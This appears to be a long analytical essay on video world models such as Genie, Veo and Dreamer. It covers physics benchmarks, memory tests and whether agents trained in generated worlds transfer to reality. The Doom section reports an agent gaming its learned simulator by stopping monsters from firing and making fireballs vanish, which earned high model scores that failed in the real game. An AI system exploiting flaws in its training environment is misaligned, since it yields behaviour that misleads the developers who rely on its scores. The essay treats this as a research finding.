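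Sora's score probably understates its physical accuracy, because its videos often cut to a new camera angle despite instructions not to, which the scoring penalises. The study also found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy, but this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only eight model versions a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.7 to count as significant. Sora's results still show that a video can look convincing without matching what would really happen.

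All of those models are now out of date, and scores have risen a good deal:

| Published | System | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sora | original | 10.0 |
| January 2025 | Runway Gen 3 | original | 22.8 |
| January 2025 | VideoPoet, given several frames | original | 29.5 |
| September 2026 | Wan2.2-14B | original | 38.3 |
| September 2026 | Wan2.2-14B with a planned chain of events | original | 44.9 |
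| November 2026 | Odyssey 3 Pro | revised | 50.0 |
| November 2026 | FLUX 3 [large] | revised | 51.1 |
| November 2026 | K2V with Wan2.2-14B | revised | 55.0 |

The fairest comparison is between models that start from a single image. The best of these scored 22.8 in 2025. *Physically Plausible Video Generation via Visual-Semantic Chain-of-Events Conditioning* (2026) reports nearly double that, 44.9.

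The benchmark was revised because the original had faults. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the original's 198 test videos and found unclear descriptions for 69 and irrelevant movement in 59. One description had a paintbrush turning on a rotating platform, but the platform was still. Models therefore sometimes scored badly because of a faulty description rather than a failure to predict the physics. Clearer descriptions raised most models' scores, while cleaning up the irrelevant movement lowered all of them. Among six models, Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, so the rise from 29.5 to 55.0 overstates the progress.

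In *K2V* (2026), a separate planner decides what the scene should look like at chosen moments, and the video model only fills in the motion between them. The chain-of-events method likewise breaks the scene into successive events before the video model generates it. Both systems beat the same video model working alone. This suggests that Gemini's planning could make Genie 4's events more accurate too, though the gain would again be partly due to the planner. *K2V* does not list Genie 4 among its entries.

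### Orbits without gravity

Physics-IQ measures what comes out of a model. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried to find out what kind of knowledge produced it. They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' next positions very accurately. Then they trained it a little further to state the force acting on a planet, and used a program that searches for simple formulas to summarise its answers. A model that had absorbed Newton's law of gravitation should have given something like

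$$F = \frac{G\, m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The program found a formula with no physical meaning, and a different one when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems.

The model got about as far as Kepler, who described the planets' orbits, but not as far as Newton, who explained them with a force. It could presumably predict the rest of each orbit from the shape of the path so far, without working out the force. The experiment shows that the model could not easily reuse what it had learned for a closely related question, which a physics student would find easy. It doesn't show that the network contained no information about gravity. A generator with the same weakness could predict well how a glass falls but not what happens when somebody changes the floor.

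The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. It learned to suggest legal moves almost without error. The researchers then trained a second small network, called a probe, to read the board from the first model's internal activity, and it got about 98% of the squares right. When they altered that activity as if a disc had changed colour, the model began suggesting moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using its representation of the board and not merely storing it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in 2023 that an even simpler probe works if it labels the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

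The two findings are compatible. Predicting Othello moves requires something like a board, because a player who doesn't know where the discs are will soon suggest an illegal move, but a model can predict the next point on a smooth orbit without representing a force. Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello models and concluded that they retained mainly what they needed to work out the next legal moves, which is less than the full position. As with the drifting discs of Rayworld, the models apparently learned only as much of the hidden state as their training task required. If the same is true of Genie, how much it has learned would depend on how often predicting its training videos requires knowing about mass, friction or what is behind a wall.

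Researchers are starting to use probes on video generators. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) generates scenes of rolling, colliding and flying objects with known speeds and directions, and tries to read those quantities from a video model's internal activity. It also varies the floor, the camera angle and the object's shape, replacing a ball with a can. This is a useful precaution because a probe that worked only for one ball on one wooden floor might be responding to how the scene looks rather than to the ball's speed.

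### Tasks that nobody trained the model for

The most favourable study of a large video model comes from Google DeepMind. In *Video Models Are Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues tested Veo 3 on tasks it had not been specifically trained for, which is what "zero-shot" means. They gave the model an image and an instruction, then checked the video it produced. They generated 18,384 videos for 62 informal tasks and seven measured ones. Some of the informal tasks tested physics, such as whether an object floats and how things fall on the Moon. In one measured task, the model had to move a marker through a small maze without crossing a wall. Veo 3 succeeded within ten attempts on 78% of the mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released about half a year earlier.

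This result counts against the simplest sceptical view, because a system that only matched pictures to similar ones would be unlikely to find the way through a new maze. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) also reports that Veo 3 respected gravity and conserved momentum in a video of a basketball bouncing down stairs. That is only one example, though, and ten attempts are a generous allowance, because an agent in a generated world can't discard nine bad videos and keep the tenth, as a filmmaker can.

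Zheng's doubt about captions applies to video generators too. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall simply because the text described it falling. In Veo 3, a language model rewrites the user's instructions before the video model receives them. Wiedemer and colleagues checked whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve some of the main tasks from the images alone. It couldn't reliably, so the video model probably did much of the solving, at least on those tasks.

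*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that video models have learned patterns that usually agree with physics but don't guarantee that physical laws will hold. This seems right, and it means that a model's average score can improve for years without ruling out a serious error in a rare case.

### Walls and dominoes

*WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) put twelve interactive models, which let the user decide what happens, through 1,006 tests lasting 10 to 60 seconds. Each test starts from an image and applies a fixed series of key presses. Some send the camera straight at a wall to see whether it stops.

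Genie 3 had the best overall score in first-person view, 70.3 out of 100, and the best physics score, 66.7. It scored 61.5 on mechanics, which covers collisions, solid objects and gravity, while none of the ten openly available models reached 8. Alibaba's own model, Happy Oyster, came third in first-person view and first in third-person view. The authors mostly work at Alibaba, so their favourable result for Genie 3 is unlikely to reflect bias towards Google.

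Genie 3 did worse at following the controls. Even with no obstacles, its movement exactly matched the command in only 62% of frames, compared with about 91% for the best model. An agent training in a simulated world can't learn what an action does if the world often carries out a different one.

Xu and colleagues found that Genie 3 was less likely to let the user pass through walls if the picture included a held object, such as a cup or a weapon, even though holding something shouldn't affect whether a wall stops a person. Telling the model in words that the viewer was human didn't fully remove the difference. One plausible explanation is that video with a weapon in view usually comes from games in which the player can't walk through walls, whereas an empty view could come from a free-floating camera. The model's treatment of walls seems to depend partly on the kind of footage it is continuing,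 much as Kang and colleagues' models matched a ball to the nearest training case.

*WMEval* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of matching actions in Project Genie, which then ran on Genie 3, and in the game engine Unity, which served as an exact reference. In one four-stage scene, an object rolls, strikes an obstacle, topples it and sets off a row of dominoes. An AI judge found the whole chain intact in only 3 of 15 Genie runs, or 20%. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere between about 4% and 48%, but even 48% would be poor.

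Other results from that scene help explain the failure. The direction of movement in Genie's video scored 0.98 for agreement with Unity's, where 1 is a perfect match. When the judge answered questions about single causes and effects, Genie's videos scored only 10 percentage points below Unity's. Each moment was mostly right, but errors at different stages ruined most of the chains. A person watching for a few seconds would probably not notice. Several of the paper's authors work for Unity, which sells an alternative to generated worlds, and Unity's physics is only an approximation of reality. Still, a missing stage in a row of dominoes is a much larger error than a slight difference in friction.

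### Going back to the same place

Testing persistence sounds easy: turn away, turn back and compare the two pictures. In practice, a model may turn 80 degrees instead of 90, and then the pictures differ even if it remembers everything. Xu and colleagues get round this by building a 3D cloud of points from the outward part of each journey and another from the return. Retention, $R$, is high if what was there before is still there. A second score, $A$, is high if the return contains nothing new. They combine the two as

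$$S = \frac{2RA}{R + A}$$

A missing tower lowers $R$, and an extra tower lowers $A$. The score is high only if both are high, so a model can't do well by leaving things out or by adding extra ones.

Genie 3 again came first, but its score fell from 80.1 in sessions of up to 15 seconds to 72.2 at 15 to 30 seconds and 61.8 at 30 to 60 seconds. The average for all twelve models fell from 65.4 to 41.3. Camera control hardly deteriorated as sessions got longer. A model can therefore keep responding smoothly to every key press while failing to keep the place the user is walking through consistent.

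Returning to exactly the same view may also be too easy a test, since a model could pass by repeating an old frame. *SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) added tests in which the camera moves forward, turns round and looks back, so the model has to work out how the same objects would appear from a new position. Genie 3 did well on views it had already shown, but scored only 0.300 out of 1 for geometry when the camera moved forward and looked back. This type of test had just 15 cases, and the judge was Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the exact figure is uncertain. The contrast still suggests that Genie 3 is better at reproducing earlier images than at keeping track of a scene's layout.

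To separate forgetting from other errors, Si and colleagues also gave six open models the same correct recording of the earlier part of the journey and had them generate only the return. They could not do this with Genie 3, which they tested through Google's web service, so its low score could include errors that built up before the camera turned round.

Other benchmarks from 2026 deal with further complications:

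- *R2M-Bench* (2026) compares each return visit with the model's consistency over a few neighbouring frames. Otherwise a model that makes everything bland and blurry could get a good score for memory.
- Chen et al. (2026), in *MemoBench*, test objects that continue to change while nobody is looking. A burning candle should be shorter when the user comes back, so an unchanged candle would be an error.
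- *Execution Before Memory* (2026) asks whether the model set the scene, whether it carried out the requested change and whether the final frame shows the result. In its own cases the change often never appeared, so there was nothing for the model to remember.
- *LongWM-Bench* (2026) extends sessions to between one and three minutes. Most earlier tests stop at about one minute, which is also roughly how far back Genie 3's visual memory reaches.

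### What viewers saw in Genie 4

There is much less evidence about Genie 4 itself. According to Popular AI, users of the discussion site Hacker News found several unrequested changes in Google's launch footage. A castle tower goes from square to round in about eleven seconds. A second castle appears in a sequence with a dragon. A motorcyclist in Hong Kong starts without a helmet and later has one, although Google's published prompt describes him as not wearing one.

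The model may have put a helmet on the bareheaded rider because motorcyclists in Hong Kong nearly always wear one. Motamed and colleagues saw the same kind of error in Lumiere, which received a video of a red pool table and immediately turned the table green. If this explanation is right, Genie 4 will be worst at preserving the details that make a scene unusual. That would be a problem for training, because developers often want simulated worlds for practising rare situations.

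These are viewers' observations, not controlled tests. Nobody counted how many objects stayed the same, and people who search a video for mistakes will find more than ordinary viewers would. But Google chose the clips and says it shortened them, so they probably show the model at its best. Google acknowledges that details drift, but such errors don't prove that Genie 4 has no internal model of the scene. A system could have a good but imperfect record, as people do when they misremember whether somebody was wearing a hat, or it could fail to use the record when it generates a frame.

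Hands-on reports about the earlier version have similar limits. The Dust Bowl trial in Starling Lab's *World Model News* (2026) is one person's impression of one scene, which lost coherence after about thirty seconds. That is consistent with the decline Xu and colleagues later measured.

Google published no physics benchmark with Genie 4, and the scores published since then are for older versions. Si and colleagues' paper came out in November 2026 but tested Genie 3. Scores for Genie 4 may appear soon, now that outside developers can use it directly.

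### How small errors add up

A simple calculation shows why long sessions are so difficult. Suppose that in every frame there is a probability $p$ that the model loses or changes a certain object, and that what happens in one frame doesn't affect the next. The chance that the object survives $n$ frames is

$$P(\text{survives}) = (1 - p)^n$$

If the model has a 0.1% chance of losing an object in each frame, then at 24 frames a second, or 1,440 frames a minute, the object's chance of lasting one minute is $0.999^{1440}$, or about 24%. Its chance of lasting two minutes is about 6%. Half of all objects would be gone after 29 seconds.

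| Chance of losing the object, per frame | Survives 1 minute | Survives 2 minutes | Survives 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 24% | 6% | practically 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 87% | 75% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 97% | 42% |

The last column matters most for agents that need to practise long tasks. A model good enough for two-minute sessions could be useless for an hour-long task in a generated warehouse. Scenes with many objects are also harder. If each of ten objects independently has a 97% chance of lasting two minutes, the chance that all ten last that long is about 74%.

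This is an illustration, not an estimate for Genie. Real errors aren't independent. An object in view is fairly safe because the model can copy it from the previous frame, and most of the risk comes when the object goes out of sight. That risk may jump once the last frame showing the object is too old for the model's memory. A mistake can also become permanent, because after the helmet has appeared, every later frame gives the model more evidence that the rider has one.

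### A test that others could repeat

The published benchmarks contain most parts of a good test for Genie 4. Anyone with developer access could combine them roughly as follows.

1. **Start from a known scene.** Build a room in a game engine and use a picture of it as the starting image, so that the correct view from every position is available for comparison. Keep the text the same in every run, and leave out any description of what should happen.

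2. **Hide an object and come back.** Put something unusual on a table, such as a blue pool ball with a red stripe. Turn away for 5, 20 or 60 seconds, and then return to the same position in half of the runs and to a new one in the other half. In a separate set of runs, keep the object in view for the same length of time. If it changes there too, the problem is general drift and not a failure to remember hidden things.

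3. **Vary one physical quantity.** Drop the ball from different heights and count the frames until it lands. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from height $h$ takes

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}$$

   where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A generated room has no reliable ruler, but the test doesn't need one, because a fall from four times the height should always take twice as long. On Earth, one metre takes about 11 frames and four metres about 22. Then change only the colour of the ball, which should make no difference.

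4. **Repeat each condition at least 100 times.** Hu and colleagues' 3 successes in 15 runs left a range of 4% to 48%. Twenty successes in 100 runs would narrow it to about 13% to 29%. Even a perfect result needs care, since 100 runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%.

5. **Count every run.** Xu and colleagues leave out physics runs in which the camera or character didn't move usably, which is reasonable for measuring physics alone but hides failures that would affect a user. Record separately whether the object appeared at the start, whether the camera followed the commands and whether the result was correct. Then publish the share of all runs that passed every check, along with the videos of those that didn't.

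## Whether skills learned in generated worlds carry over to real ones

A simulator can fail many of those tests and still be good for practice if it accurately simulates what the task depends on. An agent learning to find its way out of a railway station doesn't need dominoes to fall realistically. The training claim therefore depends less on Genie's overall accuracy than on transfer, which is whether skills learned in simulation carry over to other environments, especially the physical world.

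The launch statement that TechRadar quoted mentions training and testing together, but the two uses need different evidence because training changes an agent, while testing measures how well a finished one performs. A demonstration shows only that something happened at least once. To show that skills transfer, researchers have to train an agent in a generated world and then test it somewhere else.

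### Practice in imagination

Training inside a world model begins with a scene and a policy, the part of the agent that picks actions. The policy picks an action, the world model predicts what happens next, and the policy picks the next action based on that prediction. Researchers call the resulting sequence an imagined rollout because none of it happens in a real environment.

Something also has to hand out rewards, usually a second model that has learned to recognise success. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the total that the agent tries to increase is

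$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Another network estimates the value $v_t$, the total the agent can normally expect from its current position. Training then compares the two:

$$A_t = R_t - v_t$$

Suppose a robot usually gets a reward of 0.4 from a given position, but gets 0.7 in a rollout where it picks up a mug by the handle. The advantage $A_t$ is 0.3, so the update makes that grip more likely. A negative advantage would make it less likely. Over many rollouts, the policy moves towards whatever earns rewards in the model, which may not work in reality.

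### Fireballs that never came

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into this problem in *World Models* (2018). They used a version of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. Their model learned from 10,000 games of random play to predict a compressed version of the next frame and whether the player was about to die. An agent then trained entirely inside the model.

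An agent trained in a model of a video game could move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from firing at all, and could sometimes make a fireball vanish as it formed. Neither trick worked in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the model's predictions more random. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks something other than the likeliest continuation:

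| Temperature | Average steps survived in the model | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Two agents with near-perfect scores in the model did worse in the real game than an agent that moved at random, which survived 210 steps. At low temperatures, which made the model less random, its monsters hardly ever fired. Adding randomness brought the fireballs back and made tricks that exploited the model unreliable, but too much made the game too hard to learn from.

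The agent that scored highest in the model did worst in the real game, so Ha and Schmidhuber could tell that 1.15 was the best setting only by testing agents there.

### How small errors become large ones

The simulation lemma, from work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in the late 1990s, limits how much a policy's value in a model can differ from its value in the real environment. It compares the same fixed policy in the real environment, where the probability of each next state is $P$, and in the model, where it is $\hat{P}$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in both, so with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ the highest possible value is $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$.

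The model's error at each step is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose that for every state $s$ and action $a$ it is at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} \left|P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

The glass breaks 90% of the time on a real floor and 60% of the time in a generated kitchen, so the distance between the two probabilities is 0.3.

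Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap, over all states, between the policy's real value and its value in the model. The current reward is the same in both, so any gap must come from later steps. With probability at most $\varepsilon$, the model sends the agent to the wrong next state, which can cost no more than the maximum value of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Even from the right state, the two values may still differ by up to $\Delta$. Everything after the current step is discounted by $\gamma$, so

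$$\Delta \le \gamma\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \Delta\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

An error of 0.001 per step can therefore put the value off by up to 9.9 out of 100. At 0.01, the limit is 99, which is almost uninformative because it covers nearly the whole range. A more careful calculation, which counts each run as going wrong at most once, lowers that limit to about 50, still half of the available reward.

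The bound grows quickly because, at this discount, the agent effectively looks about 100 steps ahead, so it has about 100 chances to go wrong and each mistake can spoil about 100 later steps. If every frame is a step, 100 steps in Genie last only about four seconds. An agent that looks ten times as far ahead needs an error ten times smaller for the same proportional guarantee.

This is a worst case, since some errors cancel out and others, such as a wrong pattern on the tablecloth, don't affect a robot's task. But the lemma also requires the error to be small in every state the agent might reach, and a model is usually accurate only in states like those in its training data. Training inside the model rewards the agent for finding places where the model is wrong in its favour, as happened with the fireballs. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) also warns that small errors can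 accumulate and make a robot's control fail once it acts repeatedly on generated predictions.

### Diamonds from recordings

The strongest evidence that training inside a world model can work for a complicated world comes from Minecraft. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to find diamonds without letting it practise in the game. An earlier Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), also found diamonds, but it learned by playing the game for up to 100 million steps. Dreamer 4's only data was 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including mouse and keyboard actions. Robot makers often have to rely on recorded data in a similar way, because they can't safely rely on trial and error.

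Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the recordings. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict the rewards for 20 tasks. Finally, it improved its policy using imagined rollouts that started from moments in the recordings.

Hafner and colleagues took several precautions relevant to Genie. They penalised the policy for straying too far from how people play, which should also keep it away from situations poorly covered by the world model's training data. They hid the agent's task from the part of the model that predicts the world, so only the agent's actions could affect what happened. This avoids the fault Zheng suspects in Genie 4, where a caption describing success might cause the model to generate that success. They also left recordings selected for success out of the world model's prediction training, because these would have made its predictions too optimistic.

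The agent then played 1,000 one-hour sessions of the real game, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%, or about seven sessions. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to get a diamond. An agent based on Gemma 3, a Google model that handles text and images, was trained to imitate the same recordings and made an iron pickaxe in 11% of sessions.

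Dreamer 4 was more successful and faster after its imagined practice than before it, so the improvement didn't come only from copying people.

A diamond rate of 0.7% is low, but the skill did transfer from a model of Minecraft to the game itself. However, Minecraft has fixed rules, and the model was trained on thousands of hours of gameplay video. Genie is meant to simulate almost anything, and for most real tasks nobody has thousands of hours of recordings that include the actions taken.

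Hafner and colleagues partly answered this by giving their model the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of gameplay. On one measure of image quality, its predictions achieved 85% of the improvement that came from having all the actions rather than none. In another trial, they withheld the actions for two of the game's three worlds, which look very different from the ordinary one, and the model still achieved 76% of the improvement there. A world model might therefore learn mostly from video without recorded actions and need only a little data on how actions work.

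The Dreamer 4 paper, which also came from Google DeepMind, says that models like Genie 3 still struggle with the precise physics of object interactions and often need many processors to run one scene. The paper couldn't include Genie 3 in its comparison because that model accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" button. Dreamer 4 has a much shorter memory than Genie 3, at 9.6 seconds against about a minute, but people playing inside it completed 14 of 16 Minecraft tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. In the best earlier Minecraft model tested, they completed five.

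### SIMA 2 in Genie 3

Google has also put agents into Genie's worlds. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a version of Gemini that controls 3D games with a keyboard and mouse and succeeds the agent shown at Genie 3's launch. Google trained it in video games and research environments, then placed it in realistic city and countryside scenes generated by Genie 3, where it navigated to the places named in its instructions.

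The agent tested in Genie 3 had learned its skills elsewhere, so the test doesn't show whether skills learned in generated worlds carry over to real ones. It suggests that Genie 3's scenes are coherent enough for an agent to navigate, but the team reported examples rather than a success rate.

In a further experiment, SIMA 2 practised in Genie 3 worlds while a model based on Gemini scored its attempts, and its scores often rose by 25 points or more. It also improved in generated worlds that it hadn't practised in, so it wasn't just memorising scenes. But those worlds came from the same generator. An agent that had learned Genie's peculiarities, such as when it can walk through a wall, would have an advantage in any new Genie world but not outside Genie.

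SIMA 2 also provides some evidence on whether this kind of practice makes an agent more intelligent in general, which matters for definitions of AGI that leave out physical tasks. Training on gameplay lowered its scores in other subjects, compared with the Gemini model it started from:

| Test | After learning from recorded play | After further practice with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Code | −4.0% | −8.4% |
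| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Graduate-level science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

*SIMA 2* calls these losses modest. The training was meant to preserve Gemini's reasoning, not improve it, and it took place in ordinary games rather than Genie. Still, the results don't support the idea that practice in 3D worlds improves reasoning.

The training did improve the model's ability to act in games. Two Gemini models without it completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of the game tasks, while SIMA 2 came close to human performance in the games it had trained on.

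### Robots tested in generated video

The best evidence involving physical robots is about testing. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team adapted its video generator Veo 2 to show what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see as the arms moved. They trained it further on a large set of robot recordings so that it followed the arms' planned positions instead of a written description.

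The team tried eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar in a lunch bag, and compared the results in Veo with those on real robots. The whole study took more than 1,600 real trials. Veo ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates.

Veo also predicted how changes to a scene would affect the robots' performance. The team edited the scenes to add a soft toy, a coloured cloth or an unfamiliar object to pick up, then recreated them on real tables. For the strongest policy, Veo correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble and stray toys the least. Its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. In one generated scene, a robot told to pick up a pink brush reached for a banana instead.

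Safety testing may be the most practical use of generated worlds. In one generated scene, a robot told to "grab the red block" touched a person's hand on the way. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team rebuilt the scenes with props and saw the same behaviour, so they had found the problem without testing on a real person.

Each run lasted only eight seconds, and people had to judge whether it had succeeded. Veo also had trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere.

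*ProWorld* (2026) extended this kind of testing to tasks that often last more than half a minute. Across 12 combinations of policy and task, its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 for two other world models. It overestimated the success rates of bad policies, the opposite of Veo's bias. The best-fit line through its results predicts an 18% success rate for a policy that always fails in reality. Adding recordings of failed attempts to its training data cut this to about 11%, which fits the suspicion that models trained mostly on successes predict success too often.

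These results are good for testing, but they don't necessarily extend to training. The Gemini Robotics policies had learned from people operating real robots, so they couldn't have adapted to Veo's mistakes. If Google trained a policy inside Veo and then used Veo to grade it, the grade could be as misleading as the Doom agent's score.

In February 2026 Waymo, the self-driving car company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, announced a world model built on Genie 3. Waymo adapted it to produce both camera images and readings from lidar, the laser sensor its cars use to measure distance. Engineers can change the car's route, the road layout or the weather, and can simulate events that the cars almost never encounter, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

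This case is important because Waymo's cars drive on real streets and the company has a vast stock of real recordings to compare its simulations with. However, the announcement relied on example videos and did not measure how much safer or more capable the simulated driving had made the cars. The system is also specialised, so success would show that Genie is a good starting point for a driving simulator, which is less than Google claims for generated worlds in general.

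### The checkers game

Genie 4's own contribution is an experiment in which a generated likeness of Apollo, a real humanoid robot made by Apptronik, plays checkers. According to Zheng, Gemini 4 Argon directs the game through captions.

This is a demonstration using Argon, which was already a finished model. Nothing in the published account suggests that Argon or any robot learned from the game. The captions also did not include the joint commands that a physical Apollo would need.

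The robot example does show some useful abilities. Given a caption for the robot to put down the piece it is holding, Genie 4 has to move the arm and that piece while leaving the rest of the board unchanged. Timing is another difficulty. In a hypothetical example from Zheng, a motorcycle approaches a red light, and Gemini detects the light and sends an instruction to slow down. Genie keeps generating frames in the meantime, so the motorcycle may already be in the junction when the instruction arrives.

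As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that trained an agent in Genie 4 and then tested it anywhere else. That isn't very surprising, because outside developers have had direct access for only about two weeks. Google has had the model for longer, but the launch examples mostly show what it can generate.

Two weeks before the launch, Google showed simulated practice carrying over to a physical robot, but the simulator wasn't Genie. In *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026), Argon controls Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, and has to throw drink cans into a pedal bin. Argon built a virtual copy of the bin in MuJoCo, a conventional physics engine, and practised balancing on three legs there. The real Spot then stepped on the pedal and dropped in the cans. In the same post, Argon steered robot hands in a video world generated by Gemini Omni until they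 spelled "ARGON" in Scrabble tiles, but no physical hands repeated the task.

| Case | Where the agent practised or learned | Where researchers tried it | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber | learned model of Doom | real game | training |
| Dreamer 4 | recordings and learned model of Minecraft | real game | training |
| SIMA 2, navigation | video games and research environments | Genie 3 | demonstration |
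| SIMA 2, self-improvement | Genie 3 | other Genie 3 worlds | training |
| Gemini Robotics | recordings of real robots | Veo and real robots | testing |
| Genie 4 checkers | no reported training | Genie 4 | demonstration |
| Spot and the pedal bin | MuJoCo | real robot | demonstration of transfer |

The missing case is an agent that learned in a general-purpose generated world and then did better in the physical one.

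### Good looks and good steering

An agent can also use a world model to test plans before acting, without training in it. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare world models by how much they helped the agent. The agent proposes several plans, and the world model generates video of what each would lead to. The agent then carries out the most promising plan in a conventional simulator, which stands in for the real world, observes the result, and plans again. The study used no physical robots.

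World models generally helped. In one task, the agent had to move around to identify an object that was partly hidden or seen from an awkward angle. It succeeded 50.3% of the time without a world model and 64.8% of the time with Runway Gen4, a commercial video generator. Using Gen4 also cut the average number of steps from 6.2 to 4.1.

However, better-looking video didn't reliably lead to better decisions. Controllability, or how faithfully the video followed the agent's planned actions, mattered more. On the hidden-object task, the agent succeeded 57.7% of the time with each of two unmodified generators, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 13 billion. Further training on examples of actions and their results helped more than switching to a larger generator.

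*WorldArena* (2026) reports a similar split. Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, two commercial generators, scored highest on visual quality but showed limited gains on robot-specific measures, while models built for robots did better on structure and interaction. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, concludes that a higher score for video quality doesn't necessarily mean a better simulator. It also describes a stricter test, RoboWM-Bench, which extracts the robot's movements from a generated video and checks whether a robot could physically carry them out.

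Google's launch emphasised realism, sound and natural motion, but these findings suggest that improving how precisely Genie follows commands would help more with training agents. This was one of Genie 3's weaker points in the tests of walls and movement. Planning depends less on long, accurate worlds than training does, because the agent looks at the real scene again every few steps and can correct the model's mistakes. Meta's V-JEPA 2 has guided real robot arms in roughly this way, without generating video.

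### Who decides what counts as success

Conventional games can calculate rewards from their stored state. Genie generates frames and sound but no score, so the goals and rewards have to come from somewhere else. In the Veo study, people watched the videos to judge them, but only an automatic judge could keep up with an unlimited supply of worlds. Dreamer 4 learned to predict rewards from events logged in the Minecraft recordings, and SIMA 2 used a Gemini-based judge.

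Even a fairly good judge can mislead a beginner. Suppose that an agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and that the judge recognises 95% of successes but also passes 10% of failures. Then

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{reward}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.10} \approx 33\%$$

Two-thirds of the rewards would go to failed attempts. Once the agent succeeds 80% of the time, about 97% of rewards are correct. The judge is therefore least useful for the hard new skills that the agent is supposed to learn from a varied supply of worlds.

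Generated worlds may also be poor places to learn how to search for things. A kettle in a real house is already somewhere before an agent starts looking, but in a generated house its position may not be settled until the camera reaches the right room. An agent can still learn that kettles are usually in kitchens, which would help in a real house. But it can't learn to search thoroughly if a kettle tends to turn up wherever the agent looks, or if a cupboard it has already checked has different contents the next time.

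### Whether practice worlds need to be realistic

Robot researchers have had success with worlds that look nothing like the real one. Their method, domain randomisation, varies the simulator so widely that reality looks like just another variation. If $\xi$ stands for settings such as colour, lighting, weight and friction, the agent learns to do well on average over a whole range of them:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[V_{\xi}(\pi_\theta)\right]$$

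where $V_{\xi}(\pi_\theta)$ is the value of the agent's policy in a world with those settings. The agent can't rely on the floor being a particular colour or a block having exactly a particular weight, so it has to find a method that works for all of them.

Josh Tobin and colleagues showed in 2017 that a network trained only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures could locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. A year later, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to a required position. The real hand managed a median of 13 turns in a row before failing when the simulation's physics and appearance had been randomised, and a median of zero when they had not.

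If crude images and a wide range of weights are enough for skills to carry over to the real world, a developer could skip photorealistic video, which is a serious objection to Google's emphasis on lifelike worlds. The extra randomness in the Doom experiment helped for much the same reason that varied weights do.

But domain randomisation works best when somebody knows what to vary and can set it precisely. OpenAI's engineers could choose a range of frictions that was likely to include the real one. A Genie user can ask for an icy floor but can't set its friction to 0.1, and the same words may not produce the same ice twice. Variety also doesn't correct an error that every world shares, such as glasses that are too hard to break.

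Genie's defenders can reply that hand-built simulators offer only the variety that developers build into them. Changing the colour of a block, for example, won't teach a robot about wet towels, open umbrellas or toddlers. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* argues that developers of these simulators have to find or build every object, that soft materials and people are hard to simulate, and that matching the images to a real robot's cameras can take months. A video model's training footage already includes many such objects, materials and people.

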